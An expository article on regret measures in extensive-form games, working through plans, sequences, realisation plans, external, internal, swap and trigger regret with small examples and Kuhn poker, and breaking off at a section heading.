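# Sequence-form regret in extensive-form games

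## Game trees, plans, sequences and regret

An extensive-form game is a mathematical model of an interaction in which players move one after another, chance may intervene, and some moves or facts stay hidden from some players. Game theorists draw it as a tree, and "extensive form" means roughly "tree form". Poker is the usual example. Farina's *Game-Theoretic Decision Making in Imperfect-Information Games* (2023) also gives negotiations and auctions. The normal form, an older and simpler model, is a table of payoffs for a game in which all players make a single choice at the same time.

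When the same players repeat a game many times, a player's regret is how much more they would have earned over those rounds by playing differently against what the opponents did. It depends on which alternative is considered. The alternative may be a single plan for the whole game, used in every round. In a game with several moves, it may also be a narrower change, such as changing course each time a certain action came up at a certain decision point. The gain from that narrower change is the regret of a sequence, which *No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (Celli, Farina and colleagues, 2020) introduced as trigger regret.

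### The game tree and what players know

Farina's running example is Kuhn poker. Two players each put in a dollar, and a dealer shuffles a Jack, a Queen and a King and gives each player one card. Player 1 checks or bets another dollar. If player 1 checks, player 2 can check or bet. A player facing a bet folds or calls, and if nobody folds, the higher card wins.

The tree of an extensive-form game starts at a single node, the root. The game ends at the terminal nodes, or leaves, and each player $i$ receives a payoff $u_i(z)$ at leaf $z$. Every other node belongs to one player, and the edges leaving it represent the actions available to that player there. Some of these nodes belong to chance, a fictitious player that picks actions with fixed, known probabilities. The product of the chance probabilities on the path from the root to $z$ is written $p_c(z)$. In Kuhn poker, chance moves only once,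 to pick one of six equally likely deals, so $p_c(z)$ is 1/6 at every leaf.

In Kuhn poker, player 1 holding the Queen does not know whether player 2 has the Jack or the King. The tree has a separate node for each case, and player 1 has to act the same way at both. An information set is a group of nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart. Every node in it must offer the same actions, because otherwise the player could use the available actions to distinguish the nodes. Player 1 has six information sets, one for each card at the opening move and one for each card after player 1 checks and player 2 bets.

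Nearly everything that follows assumes perfect recall, meaning that a player never forgets what they knew or did. Ferrando and Kohn (2026), in *Baseball, An Extensive-Form Game-Theoretic Duel*, state it as two conditions. First, no path through the tree may cross the same information set twice. Second, if two nodes lie in the same information set, the player must have passed through the same earlier information sets, and taken the same actions there, to reach either one. A game breaks the second condition if a player chooses between two doors and later, in one information set, no longer knows which one they chose. With perfect recall, exactly one history of the player's own actions leads to each information set, though the opponents' actions may differ from node to node.

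### A small game with two decisions

Kuhn poker is already too large to calculate regrets by hand, so we use a smaller game. Player 1 first chooses $a$ or $b$ at information set $I$. Action $b$ ends the game with payoff 1. After $a$, player 2 picks L or R, and player 1 then chooses $c$ or $d$ at information set $J$ without seeing player 2's choice. For player 1, $c$ is better if player 2 picked L, and $d$ is better if player 2 picked R.

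| Moves | Payoff to player 1 |
|---|---|
| $b$ | 1 |
| $a$, L, $c$ | 3 |
| $a$, L, $d$ | 0 |
| $a$, R, $c$ | 0 |
| $a$, R, $d$ | 2 |

Information set $J$ contains two nodes, one after L and one after R. Both come after player 1's own move $a$, so the game has perfect recall. There is no chance move, so $p_c(z) = 1$ for every $z$. Player 2's payoffs don't affect player 1's regret, so the example omits them.

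### Plans

A plan for player $i$, written $\pi_i$, fixes one action at each of that player's information sets, whether or not play reaches it. It is also called a "pure strategy" or "normal-form plan". In the small game, player 1 has four plans: $ac$, $ad$, $bc$ and $bd$. Player 2 has two, L and R.

The plan $bc$ names $c$ at $J$, even though a player who follows it ends the game with $b$ and never reaches $J$. No observer could tell it from $bd$. Many authors therefore merge the two and work with reduced plans, which here are $ac$, $ad$ and $b$. Celli and colleagues keep them separate, which is useful because some measures of past play, including counterfactual regret, depend on what the player would have done at $J$ even in rounds where play stopped before it.

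A joint plan $\pi$ consists of one plan for each player. Together with chance, it determines how the game ends. This game has eight joint plans, and $(ad, \text{R})$, for instance, leads to the payoff 2. A player may also randomise over plans by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over plans.

The number of plans grows exponentially with the number of decision points, since a player with $d$ decision points and $A$ actions at each has $A^d$ plans (Kroer 2022, *Lecture Note 6*). Suppose that chance picks one of 20 events, the player learns which one, and the player then makes a single two-way decision. The player acts only once in any play of this game, but a plan must specify an action for each of the 20 events, so there are $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 plans. Merging does not reduce this number, because none of the player's own moves rules out any of the 20 information sets.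 In *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*, von Stengel draws the same tree with an opponent in place of chance, and also counts 8,192 plans for a simplified poker game with 13 information sets.

### Sequences

A sequence is much smaller than a plan. It lists the player's own actions on the way to one information set, followed by one action there. It can be written as just its last step, $\sigma = (I, a)$, because under perfect recall only one list of the player's earlier actions leads to $I$. The empty sequence $\varnothing$ represents a player who has not yet moved.

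von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman (2002), in *Computing normal form perfect equilibria for extensive two-person games*, give the count. A player has one sequence for each action at each information set, plus the empty one:

$$1 + \sum_{I} |A(I)|,$$

where $A(I)$ is the set of actions at $I$. For the player who faces 20 events this makes $1 + 20 \cdot 2 = 41$. With 30 events the plans number more than a billion and the sequences 61. Plans multiply with every further information set, while sequences only add up, and there can never be more of them than the tree has nodes.

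In the small game player 1 has five sequences: $\varnothing$, $(I,a)$, $(I,b)$, $(J,c)$ and $(J,d)$. The sequence $(J,c)$ stands for "$a$, then $c$". Player 1 has only four plans, so sequences save nothing here, but they do in larger games. The plan $ac$ contains the sequences $\varnothing$, $(I,a)$ and $(J,c)$. The plan $bc$ contains $\varnothing$ and $(I,b)$ but not $(J,c)$, because $(J,c)$ includes the move $a$, which $bc$ does not make.

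### Realisation plans

Counting sequences would be idle if a player could not randomise over them as one randomises over plans. A realisation plan does this. It gives each sequence $\sigma$ a number $x(\sigma)$, the probability with which the player makes all the moves in $\sigma$, assuming that the opponents and chance allow it. The numbers must not be negative, and they must satisfy

$$x(\varnothing) = 1, \qquad \sum_{a \in A(I)} x(I,a) = x(\sigma(I)) \quad \text{for every information set } I,$$

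where $\sigma(I)$ is the player's sequence leading to $I$. In words, whatever probability arrives at an information set has to leave it again, split among the actions. For the small game the conditions are

$$x(\varnothing)=1, \qquad x(I,a) + x(I,b) = 1, \qquad x(J,c) + x(J,d) = x(I,a).$$

Suppose player 1 chooses $a$ with probability 0.6 and, once at $J$, chooses $c$ with probability 0.25. Then $x(I,a)=0.6$, $x(I,b)=0.4$, $x(J,c)=0.6 \cdot 0.25 = 0.15$ and $x(J,d)=0.45$. Dividing by $x(I,a)$ recovers the probabilities at $J$, for example $0.15 / 0.6 = 0.25$ for $c$. If $x(I,a)=0$, the division is undefined, but the player never reaches $J$, so any probabilities there give the same $x$.

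von Stengel (1999), in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*, proves that these linear conditions are exactly the right ones. Every mixed strategy produces numbers that satisfy them, and every set of numbers that satisfies them comes from some mixed strategy. Two mixed strategies with the same realisation plan reach every node of the tree with the same probability, whatever the opponent does. So for the player with 20 two-way decisions, 41 numbers tied together by 21 equations carry all that matters for the payoffs of a distribution over a million plans.

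A behaviour strategy gives the probability of each action at each information set. It describes the same conduct as a sequence-form strategy and takes no more numbers. However, Farina, Celli and colleagues (2021) explain in *Simple Uncoupled No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* that the probability of an end position is then a product of several of the player's own numbers, so the expected payoff is no longer a well-behaved function of them.

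In the small game, averaging the action probabilities of two plans can change the expected payoff. Let $p$ be the probability of $a$ and $q$ the probability of $c$ at $J$, and let player 2 choose L. Player 1's expected payoff is $(1-p) + 3pq$. The plan $ac$ has $p=q=1$ and earns 3; the plan $bd$ has $p=q=0$ and earns 1. A player who tosses a fair coin between these plans earns 2 on average. Averaging the probabilities gives $p=q=\tfrac12$, which earns only $0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25$. Averaging the realisation plans instead gives $x(I,a) = x(I,b) = x(J,c) = 0.5$ and $x(J,d) = 0$, with a payoff of $0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.5 \cdot 3 = 2$, the same as the coin toss.

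In general, if player 2 plays L with probability $y_L$ and R with probability $y_R$, player 1 expects

$$x(I,b) + 3\,x(J,c)\,y_L + 2\,x(J,d)\,y_R.$$

Each term belongs to one end position and contains a single entry of player 1's realisation plan, so the sum is linear in $x$. Against an even mixture of L and R, the realisation plan computed above (0.6, 0.4, 0.15, 0.45) has an expected payoff of $0.4 + 0.225 + 0.45 = 1.075$. Learning rules for these games rely heavily on this linearity.

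The plans $bc$ and $bd$ have the same realisation plan, with a 1 at $\varnothing$ and $(I,b)$ and a 0 everywhere else. The intended move at $J$ is therefore lost, but this does not affect payoffs.

### History of the sequence form

Researchers found the idea at least four times. The earliest publication is Romanovsky's *Reduction of a game with complete memory to a matricial game* (1962), a three-page note in the *Doklady* of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Later authors often spell the name Romanovskii. According to von Stengel in the 1999 survey, Romanovsky turned a two-person zero-sum game (one in which a player's gain is the other's loss) into a matrix game that has linear constraints on the strategies and is equivalent to the sequence form. Elena Yanovskaya relaxed the assumption of perfect recall in 1970. English-speaking researchers overlooked both works for decades.

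Reinhard Selten defined strategy spaces over sequences in 1988 to use their linearity, without computation in mind. In 1992 Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo published an algorithm that solves two-person zero-sum games in time polynomial in the size of the tree. They described one player by sequences but the other by plans, so their linear program could have exponentially many inequalities, which the algorithm generated as needed. Von Stengel (1996), in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*, used sequences for both players, which makes the size of the linear program proportional to that of the tree. In the same year Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel extended the method to two-person games that are not zero-sum, where the task becomes a linear complementarity problem, a system of linear conditions in which certain pairs of variables may not both be positive.

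Von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman compared the sequence form with the reduced normal form on a computer. They found that typical games with several hundred nodes took less than a minute in the sequence form, and they judged the larger ones hopeless in the reduced normal form. Poker programs later used sequence-form methods on trees with millions of nodes. Ferrando and Kohn's application, from August 2026, is a baseball plate appearance in which the pitcher picks a pitch, the batter decides whether to swing without knowing which pitch is coming, and chance determines the result.

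In all of these uses, the analyst knows the game's rules and payoffs in full and computes an equilibrium. Regret becomes relevant when players instead learn by playing the game repeatedly.

### Repeated play and external regret

Let the players repeat the game for $T$ rounds. In round $t$ each player $i$ settles on a plan $\pi_i^t$, and $\pi_{-i}^t$ stands for the plans of the opponents in that round. In the small game, take these four rounds:

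| Round | Joint plan | Payoff earned | $ac$ would have earned | $ad$ would have earned | $b$ would have earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(ac, \text{R})$ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | $(ac, \text{R})$ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | $(ad, \text{L})$ | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | $(bc, \text{L})$ | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The column for $b$ covers both $bc$ and $bd$. Player 1 guessed wrong at $J$ three times, then switched away from $a$ in a round where $ac$ would have given a payoff of 3.

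The empirical frequency of play is the share of rounds in which each joint plan occurred. Here $(ac,\text{R})$ has frequency 1/2, $(ad,\text{L})$ and $(bc,\text{L})$ have 1/4 each, and the other five joint plans have 0. These frequencies omit the order of the rounds, but regret does not depend on it, so the frequencies and the number of rounds are enough to compute regret.

External regret compares what the player earned with what the single best plan would have earned if the player had used it every time:

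$$R_i^T = \max_{\hat\pi_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(\hat\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^t) \; - \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(\pi_i^t, \pi_{-i}^t).$$

Here $u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ is the payoff when the players use these plans, averaged over chance moves if there are any. Over the four rounds, the best fixed plan, $ac$, earns 6 and actual play earned 1, so the external regret is $6 - 1 = 5$, or 1.25 per round. Allowing $\hat\pi_i$ to be a mixed strategy would not change the regret, since a mixture of the plans earns a weighted average of 6, 4 and 4.

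External regret uses a modest benchmark, the best single plan fixed for all rounds but chosen after seeing all of player 2's choices. A player who knew player 2's choice in advance in each round would have played $ad$ twice and $ac$ twice and earned 10, but no learning rule could meet that standard against an unpredictable opponent.

The calculation also holds player 2's plans fixed. If player 1 had played $ac$ four times in a row, player 2 might have noticed and switched to R, and player 1 would not have received the 6. The comparison can therefore mislead when both players adapt to each other. In round 4, player 1 chose $b$, which ended the game before player 2 could move. The L in that round is only what player 2 had planned to play, so calculating regret requires knowing the opponents' full plans, not just the moves they made.

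A regret minimiser is a learning rule whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its regret per round tends to zero. If regret stays below $10\sqrt{T}$, for example, regret per round is at most 1 after 100 rounds and at most 0.1 after 10,000. We cannot tell from four rounds whether player 1 is using such a rule. Celli and colleagues describe a regret minimiser as a device that supplies a decision for each round and then receives the payoffs that the possible decisions had in that round.

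### Internal regret

External regret lumps all rounds together. Internal regret sorts them by the plan that the player used and asks, for each pair of plans, what the player would have gained by using the second whenever they used the first:

$$\max_{\pi_i,\, \hat\pi_i} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}[\pi_i^t = \pi_i] \, \bigl( u_i(\hat\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^t) - u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^t) \bigr).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. On the four rounds the possible swaps yield these gains:

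| Plan used | Rounds | Gain from switching to $ac$ | to $ad$ | to $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $ac$ | 1, 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| $ad$ | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| $bc$ | 4 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Sum | | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The internal regret is the largest single entry, 4, for playing $ad$ in place of $ac$. Player 1 picked $ac$ only in rounds where player 2 picked R, and would have done better playing $ad$ in those rounds. External regret does not capture this, because $ad$ is not the best plan over all four rounds.

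The sums in the last row are the gains from playing one plan throughout, and the largest of them is the external regret of 5. External regret can therefore never exceed internal regret times the number of plans, so a rule that keeps internal regret growing slowly does the same for external regret. Slow growth of external regret does not guarantee slow growth of internal regret. In three other rounds of the same game, $(ac,\text{L})$, $(ad,\text{R})$ and $(bc,\text{L})$, Player 1 earns $3 + 2 + 1 = 6$. The best fixed plan, $ac$, also earns $3 + 0 + 3 = 6$, so external regret is 0, but replacing $bc$ by $ac$ in the last round would have gained 2. If the players repeat this cycle forever, external regret is zero after each full cycle while internal regret grows by 2 every three rounds.

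Internal regret over whole plans is an unwieldy standard for games with many decisions. The player with 20 two-way decisions has more than a trillion ordered pairs of plans to check. Sorting rounds by plan also produces groups too small to be useful. If this player settles each decision by a fair coin toss, hundreds of rounds will usually pass before any plan repeats, and until then each group contains a single round. With hindsight the player can always find a plan that was best for one particular round, so regrets measured on single rounds reflect mostly luck. Celli and colleagues sort the rounds by sequence instead. In the 20-event game this gives 40 groups, one for each non-empty sequence, and each contains about half of the coin-tossing player's rounds.

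## The regret of a single sequence

Sorting the rounds by sequence determines which rounds to examine, but we still need to define what to compare in them. All rounds in the group for $(J,c)$ share the player's earlier move $a$, so only the play from $J$ onwards can differ. The comparison therefore uses the value a plan earns below a particular information set. Celli and colleagues compute this value backwards from the end of the game.

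### Continuation value

The building block is the immediate payoff of an action. After player $i$ takes action $a$ at information set $I$, the game may end before player $i$ has to decide anything again. Let $\tilde Z(I,a)$ be the set of end positions where this happens, and let $\Pi_{-i}(z)$ be the set of opponents' plans that make every move needed to reach $z$. The immediate payoff in round $t$ is

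$$u_i^t[I,a] = \sum_{z \in \tilde Z(I,a)} u_i(z)\, p_c(z)\; \mathbb{1}[\pi_{-i}^t \in \Pi_{-i}(z)].$$

An end position adds to this sum only if the opponents' plans in round $t$ lead to it, and its payoff is weighted by its chance probability. In the small game, action $b$ has an immediate payoff of 1 in every round. Action $a$ has an immediate payoff of 0, because player 1 always acts again at $J$ before the game ends. At $J$, action $c$ has an immediate payoff of 3 when player 2 plans L and 0 when player 2 plans R. For action $d$, these payoffs are 0 and 2.

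The continuation value adds what the player collects at later information sets:

$$V_I^t(\pi_i) = \sum_{J \in C(I,a)} V_J^t(\pi_i) \; + \; u_i^t[I,a].$$

Here $a = \pi_i(I)$ is the plan's action at $I$, and $C(I,a)$ is the set of information sets where player $i$ may act next after choosing $a$ at $I$. The formula is recursive, but each step moves further down the tree, so the calculation stops at the player's last decisions.

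An example from Kuhn poker uses both parts of the formula. Suppose player 1 holds the Queen, and player 2 plans to bet or call with the King and to check or fold with the Jack. Each of the two deals that give player 1 the Queen has probability 1/6. If player 1 bets, the Jack folds and the King calls, so betting is worth $(1-2)/6 = -1/6$. If player 1 checks, the Jack also checks and player 1 wins a dollar, for an immediate payoff of 1/6. The King bets, taking player 1 to another information set, where folding is worth $-1/6$ and calling $-2/6$. Checking and then folding is therefore worth 0, and checking and then calling $-1/6$.

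These values are weighted by the probability of being dealt each card. A player who holds the Queen loses half a dollar on average by betting, and multiplying that loss by the 1/3 probability of being dealt the Queen gives the continuation value of $-1/6$. With this weighting, the values for the Jack, the Queen and the King add up to the expected payoff of the whole game.

The continuation value at $I$ depends on the opponents' plans and on the player's own actions at $I$ and below, but not on the player's earlier moves. In round 4 of the example, player 1 used $bc$ against L and earned 1, but the continuation value at $J$ is $V_J^4(bc) = 3$, because $c$ would have earned 3 if player 1 had reached $J$. If the opponents' plans keep play away from $I$, every plan has a continuation value of 0 there.

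### The definition

Let $\Pi_i(I)$ be the set of player $i$'s plans whose own moves lead to $I$, and let $\Pi_i(\sigma)$ be the set of those that also choose $a$ there, where $\sigma = (I,a)$. Let the indicator $m_\sigma^t$ be 1 if the player's plan in round $t$ belongs to $\Pi_i(\sigma)$, and 0 otherwise. In the definition of Celli and colleagues, an alternative plan $\hat\pi_i$ gains

$$G_\sigma^T(\hat\pi_i) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} m_\sigma^t \, \bigl( V_I^t(\hat\pi_i) - V_I^t(\pi_i^t) \bigr),$$

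and the regret of $\sigma$ after $T$ rounds, $R_\sigma^T$, is the largest gain that any plan in $\Pi_i(I)$ achieves.

The regret of the sequence ending with action $a$ at $I$ is measured over the rounds in which the player's plan led to $I$ and chose $a$. It is the most that any one course of play from $I$ onwards would have earned in those rounds, minus what the plans earned from $I$ onwards.

The indicator depends only on the player's own plan, so it can equal 1 even when an opponent or a chance move kept the game from reaching $I$. If an opponent's plan ruled out $I$, both continuation values are 0 and the round adds nothing to the regret. Chance moves enter through the probabilities $p_c(z)$, so the regret averages over the possible deals and does not depend on which card the player actually got.

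The alternative $\hat\pi_i$ may change the action at $I$ and any later actions, but no earlier ones. These are the options of a player who has followed a plan until it calls for $a$ at $I$ and only then considers doing something else. Requiring $\hat\pi_i$ to lead to $I$ does not restrict how the player can act from $I$ onwards, since every possible course of play from there belongs to some plan that leads to $I$.

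A player who wishes they had never reached $I$ has to look at the regret of an earlier sequence. In the small game, the alternatives for $(J,c)$ are $c$ and $d$, and $b$ is an alternative only for the two sequences that end at $I$. Leaving out $b$ makes no difference in this game. If player 2 picks L in a share $y$ of the rounds, $c$ earns $3y$ per round and $d$ earns $2(1-y)$. Both earn 1.2 at $y = 0.4$, and at any other $y$ the better one earns more than that, so it always beats the 1 from $b$.

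Finally, the alternative must be the same in all the selected rounds. It may prescribe different actions at different information sets, but it cannot prescribe $c$ at $J$ in one round and $d$ at $J$ in another. Without this restriction, the benchmark would be perfect foresight, which no learning rule can match against an unpredictable opponent.

### The four regrets of the example

Player 1 has four sequences besides the empty one, and the four-round history gives each of them a regret.

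| Sequence | Rounds that count | Earned from there on | Alternatives would have earned | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(I,a)$ | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | $ac$: 3, $ad$: 4, $b$: 3 | 4 |
| $(I,b)$ | 4 | 1 | $ac$: 3, $ad$: 0, $b$: 1 | 2 |
| $(J,c)$ | 1, 2 | 0 | $c$: 0, $d$: 4 | 4 |
| $(J,d)$ | 3 | 0 | $c$: 3, $d$: 0 | 3 |

The best alternative for $(I,a)$ is $ad$, which keeps the action $a$. A positive regret for a sequence therefore does not mean that its last action was a mistake. Here $a$ was a good move, but the choice at $J$ that followed it cost player 1 money.

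Only two rounds count for $(J,c)$, although player 1's plan named $c$ at $J$ three times. The third was round 4, where the plan $bc$ ended the game with $b$ before reaching $J$. Replacing $c$ by $d$ in that plan would have changed nothing, because $bc$ and $bd$ both earn 1. But the continuation values at $J$ against L are 3 for $c$ and 0 for $d$, so without the indicator round 4 would add $0 - 3 = -3$ to the regret. The regret would fall from 4 to 1, because a round that never reached $J$ would cancel most of the loss from the two rounds in which player 1 did play $c$.

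The four regrets overlap because rounds 1 and 2 count towards both $(I,a)$ and $(J,c)$, and round 3 counts towards both $(I,a)$ and $(J,d)$. Adding them up therefore makes no sense. Their total is 13, but even with perfect foresight player 1 would have earned 10 instead of 1, a gain of only 9.

### A bound on external regret

The regrets of actions at the same information set do not overlap in this way, because a plan chooses exactly one action there. The sum of the regrets at the player's first information set is an upper bound on the external regret. In the example, $(I,a)$ and $(I,b)$ have regrets of 4 and 2, which add up to 6, and the external regret is 5.

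The proof is short. Suppose that player $i$ always makes the first decision at the same information set $I$. Every plan then leads to $I$, and two plans can differ in payoff only through what they earn from $I$ onwards, so

$$R_i^T = \max_{\hat\pi_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl( V_I^t(\hat\pi_i) - V_I^t(\pi_i^t) \bigr).$$

In each round the plan picks exactly one action at $I$, so the sum over rounds splits into one sum per action:

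$$R_i^T = \max_{\hat\pi_i} \sum_{a \in A(I)} G_{(I,a)}^T(\hat\pi_i) \;\le\; \sum_{a \in A(I)} R_{(I,a)}^T.$$

The inequality holds because the left side must use the same $\hat\pi_i$ for all actions, while the right side may use a different one for each. In the example, the best alternative is $ad$ for $(I,a)$ and $ac$ for $(I,b)$. A player who had to use one plan for all four rounds would have gained $3+2 = 5$ with $ac$ or $4-1 = 3$ with $ad$.

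A player can have several possible first information sets. In Kuhn poker, for example, player 1 has one for each card. The choices after one card do not restrict the choices after another, so the same argument works for each card separately, and the external regret is at most the sum of the regrets of all six opening actions. If the regret of every sequence grows more slowly than the number of rounds, external regret does too.

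The reverse is false. In the earlier three-round cycle $(ac,\text{L})$, $(ad,\text{R})$, $(bc,\text{L})$, external regret never rises above 0, but the regret of $(I,b)$ grows by 2 with every cycle, because $ac$ would have earned 3 where $b$ earned 1. The bound still holds, since the regret of $(I,a)$ falls by 2 with every cycle. In the two rounds with $a$, player 1 earned $3+2 = 5$ by playing $c$ against $\text{L}$ and $d$ against $\text{R}$, while the best fixed alternative earns only 3. A sequence can thus have negative regret if the player varied later choices successfully. This cannot happen at a player's last decision, because keeping the same action is always one of the alternatives.

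### Comparison with internal regret over plans

In the 20-event game, computing internal regret over whole plans takes more than a trillion comparisons, while computing the regrets of the sequences takes 40, one for each action at each information set, because each action has only one alternative.

The two measures can also differ enormously in size. Suppose that in this game "left" always yields 1 more than "right" after the first event, and that the other 19 decisions do not affect the payoff. A player who settles each decision by a coin toss plans "right" for the first event in about half of the rounds. Each time, this lowers the expected payoff by 1/20, the probability of the event, so the regret of that sequence is about 1/40 per round. In internal regret, this mistake is divided among the 524,288 plans that contain "right" at the first event, so in the long run the largest regret for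 any pair of plans is about 1/20,971,520 per round. Internal regret over plans can therefore be tiny even when the player makes a simple mistake half the time.

Swap regret avoids this problem by adding up the gains from replacing each plan with its best substitute. In the four-round example it is $4+3+2 = 9$, from replacing $ac$ with $ad$, $ad$ with $ac$, and $bc$ with $ac$. Swap regret is never smaller than the regret of a sequence $\sigma$, because changing course whenever $\sigma$ comes up is one way of substituting plans.

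Swap regret is computationally hard to minimize. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (2023) applies a general reduction to tree-form games to compute approximate correlated equilibria, in which no player would gain much by replacing one whole plan with another. The computation takes polynomial time when the tolerated error is a fixed constant.

### Two uses of the name

The term "sequence-form regret" can cause confusion, because several recent papers use similar words for something else. They mean external regret, calculated with realisation plans instead of plans. *Equilibrium Computation in Extensive-Form Games with Stochastic Action Sets* (2026) defines external regret over a player's set of strategies and notes that in extensive-form games this is typically the set of sequence-form strategies. Sullins and Kash (2026), in *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction*, call the result "sequence-form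 external regret". With $x^t$ for the realisation plan in round $t$ and $g^t$ for the vector of payoffs that the opponent's play attaches to each sequence, their formula is

$$\max_{\hat x} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \langle g^t, \hat x - x^t \rangle,$$

where the angle brackets stand for multiplying matching entries and adding up the products.

Over the four rounds, the payoff vectors sum to 4 at $(I,b)$, 6 at $(J,c)$, 4 at $(J,d)$ and 0 at the other two sequences. The best fixed realisation plan puts probability 1 on $(I,a)$ and $(J,c)$ and earns 6. Player 1 earned 1, so the sequence-form external regret is 5. This must equal the external regret over plans, because the payoff is linear in the realisation plan. Here "sequence-form" describes how the strategies are written. The regret of a sequence, by contrast, is defined for one particular $\sigma$ and counts only the rounds in which $\sigma$ came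 up.

Sullins and Kash prove that, for their learning rule in certain two-player zero-sum games, sequence-form external regret stays below a constant however many rounds are played. The games must have an equilibrium in which each player's own moves lead to each of their information sets with positive probability. This bound does not by itself limit the regret of any single sequence. In the three-round cycle, external regret satisfies an even stricter bound, yet the regret of $(I,b)$ grows without limit.

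### Where the idea came from

The idea of changing course when a particular action comes up is older than the name "trigger regret". Gordon, Greenwald and Marks (2008), in *No-Regret Learning in Convex Games*, were dissatisfied with external regret because a learner can have none and still have done better by always replacing one particular action with another. They measured regret against a set of transformations, which are rules that turn each strategy the learner used into another strategy. The regret is the gain from the best rule in the set. This is external regret if the set consists of the rules that always return one fixed strategy, and swap regret if it contains every possible rule.

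For tree-form games, Gordon and colleagues defined an intermediate set, the extensive-form transformations. Each transformation consists of some of the player's actions and a new course of play for each. Whenever the original strategy is about to take one of these actions, the player follows the new course instead. None of these actions may come after another on the same path, so that the player can reach each of them. Gordon and colleagues also wrote the transformations as matrices, which makes it possible to learn against all of them at once.

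Their worked example has the same shape as player 1's side of the small game: one action ends the player's decisions and another leads to a second choice. One transformation they describe amounts to playing $a$ and then $c$ in place of $b$. In the four-round history this switch gains 2, the regret of $(I,b)$. A single extensive-form transformation can combine several such switches. Playing $ac$ in place of $b$, $d$ in place of $c$, and $c$ in place of $d$ gains $2+4+3 = 9$. Player 1's regret against these transformations is therefore 9, although no single sequence has a regret above 4.

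In *A Sampling-Based Approach to Computing Equilibria in Succinct Extensive-Form Games* (2012, first appeared in 2009), Dudík and Gordon restricted the rule to one switch at a time. Their "causal deviation" has three parts: an information set, an action there, and a strategy to follow once that action comes up. They call the information set and the action together the trigger. The regret for a joint plan is the payoff with the deviation minus the payoff without it. They point out that a player could gain more by using several triggers, but no more than the largest gain from one trigger times the number of triggers. In the example this limit is $4 \cdot 4 = 16$, which is above the 9 that player 1 could have gained.

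The maximum in the definition of $R_\sigma^T$ runs over all plans that lead to $I$, and there may be far too many to list. Dudík and Gordon dealt with the same problem for causal deviations. One of their test games, a three-player version of Indian poker in which players see everyone's card except their own, has up to $10^{70}$ causal deviations with eight cards. Dynamic programming, which solves a problem from its smallest parts upwards, finds the best deviation without listing them all.

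The same method gives the regret of $(I,a)$ in the small game. Over rounds 1, 2 and 3, $c$ would have earned 3 in total at $J$ and $d$ would have earned 4, so the best continuation at $J$ is worth 4. At $I$, $b$ is worth 3 and $a$ followed by the best continuation is worth 4. Player 1 actually earned 0, so the regret is 4. Each information set below $I$ needs only one such comparison, because perfect recall ensures that choices in separate branches do not interfere with each other.

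Dudík and Gordon used these regrets to compute an equilibrium centrally, with full knowledge of the game. In *No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated and Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, a preprint from April 2020, Celli, Marchesi and colleagues turned the trigger into a measure of past play, with a separate running total for each sequence. They called it "internal trigger agent regret" and presented it as a form of internal regret suited to extensive-form games. The trigger agent is an imaginary player who follows all recommendations until the trigger comes up, then plays independently until the end of the game. In repeated play, the recommendations are the player's own plans.

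The word "internal" is well justified when a player has only one information set. Each plan is then a single action, and the regret of $(I,a)$ is the gain from replacing $a$ with the best other action whenever the player chose it. The largest of these regrets is exactly the internal regret. With more than one information set, the two quantities can differ, as the coin-tossing player shows. The version published later in 2020 calls the measure "trigger regret" and describes it as an extension of internal regret.

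The two groups' claims to be first are hard to reconcile. Gordon and colleagues wrote in 2008 that they knew of no earlier algorithm for extensive-form regret, and that players who all used one would approach the set of extensive-form correlated equilibria. The 2020 papers present their learning rule as the first that leads independent players to that set. But the methods differ. In every round, the 2008 algorithm has to find a strategy for the whole game that a particular transformation leaves almost unchanged. The 2020 algorithm avoids this by giving each information set its own small learning problems.

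## Writing the regret as a difference of reach terms

The recursion for the continuation value is convenient for calculation, but it makes it hard to see which outcomes of the game a change of plan affects. Unfolding the recursion gives a sum over end positions, so two plans differ in value only through the end positions they lead to.

### Reach terms

Let $Z(I)$ be the set of end positions whose path from the root passes through $I$. For $z$ in $Z(I)$, the reach term $\rho_{I\to z}^{\pi_i}$ equals 1 if player $i$'s plan picks the action leading to $z$ at $I$ and at each of the player's later information sets on the path to $z$, and 0 otherwise.

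What the plan does before $I$ does not affect its reach terms from $I$. In the small game, $bc$ ends the game at $I$, so its reach term from $I$ to the end position $(a, \text{L}, c)$ is 0. Its reach term from $J$ to the same end position is 1, because $bc$ names $c$ at $J$. The opponents' moves do not affect reach terms either, so the plan $ac$ has a reach term of 1 for both $(a,\text{L},c)$ and $(a,\text{R},c)$, although at most one of them can happen in a round.

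The reach term of a joint plan adds the opponents. It multiplies the player's own part by the indicator from the immediate payoff, written $o_z(\pi_{-i})$ for short, which is 1 if the opponents' plans allow $z$ and 0 otherwise:

$$\rho^{(\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i})}_{I\to z} = o_z(\pi_{-i})\; \rho^{\pi_i}_{I\to z}.$$

Player $i$'s factor covers the path from $I$ onward, while the opponents' factor covers the path from the root, so it is 0 if their earlier moves kept play from reaching $I$.

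Chance appears in neither factor, so a joint plan can lead to several end positions. In Kuhn poker, every joint plan reaches two end positions below the information set where player 1 holds the Queen, one for each card player 2 may hold, and each has chance probability 1/6. Morrill, D'Orazio and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games*, instead count chance as a player, so in their notation a complete set of pure strategies always leads to a single outcome.

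### The identity and its proof

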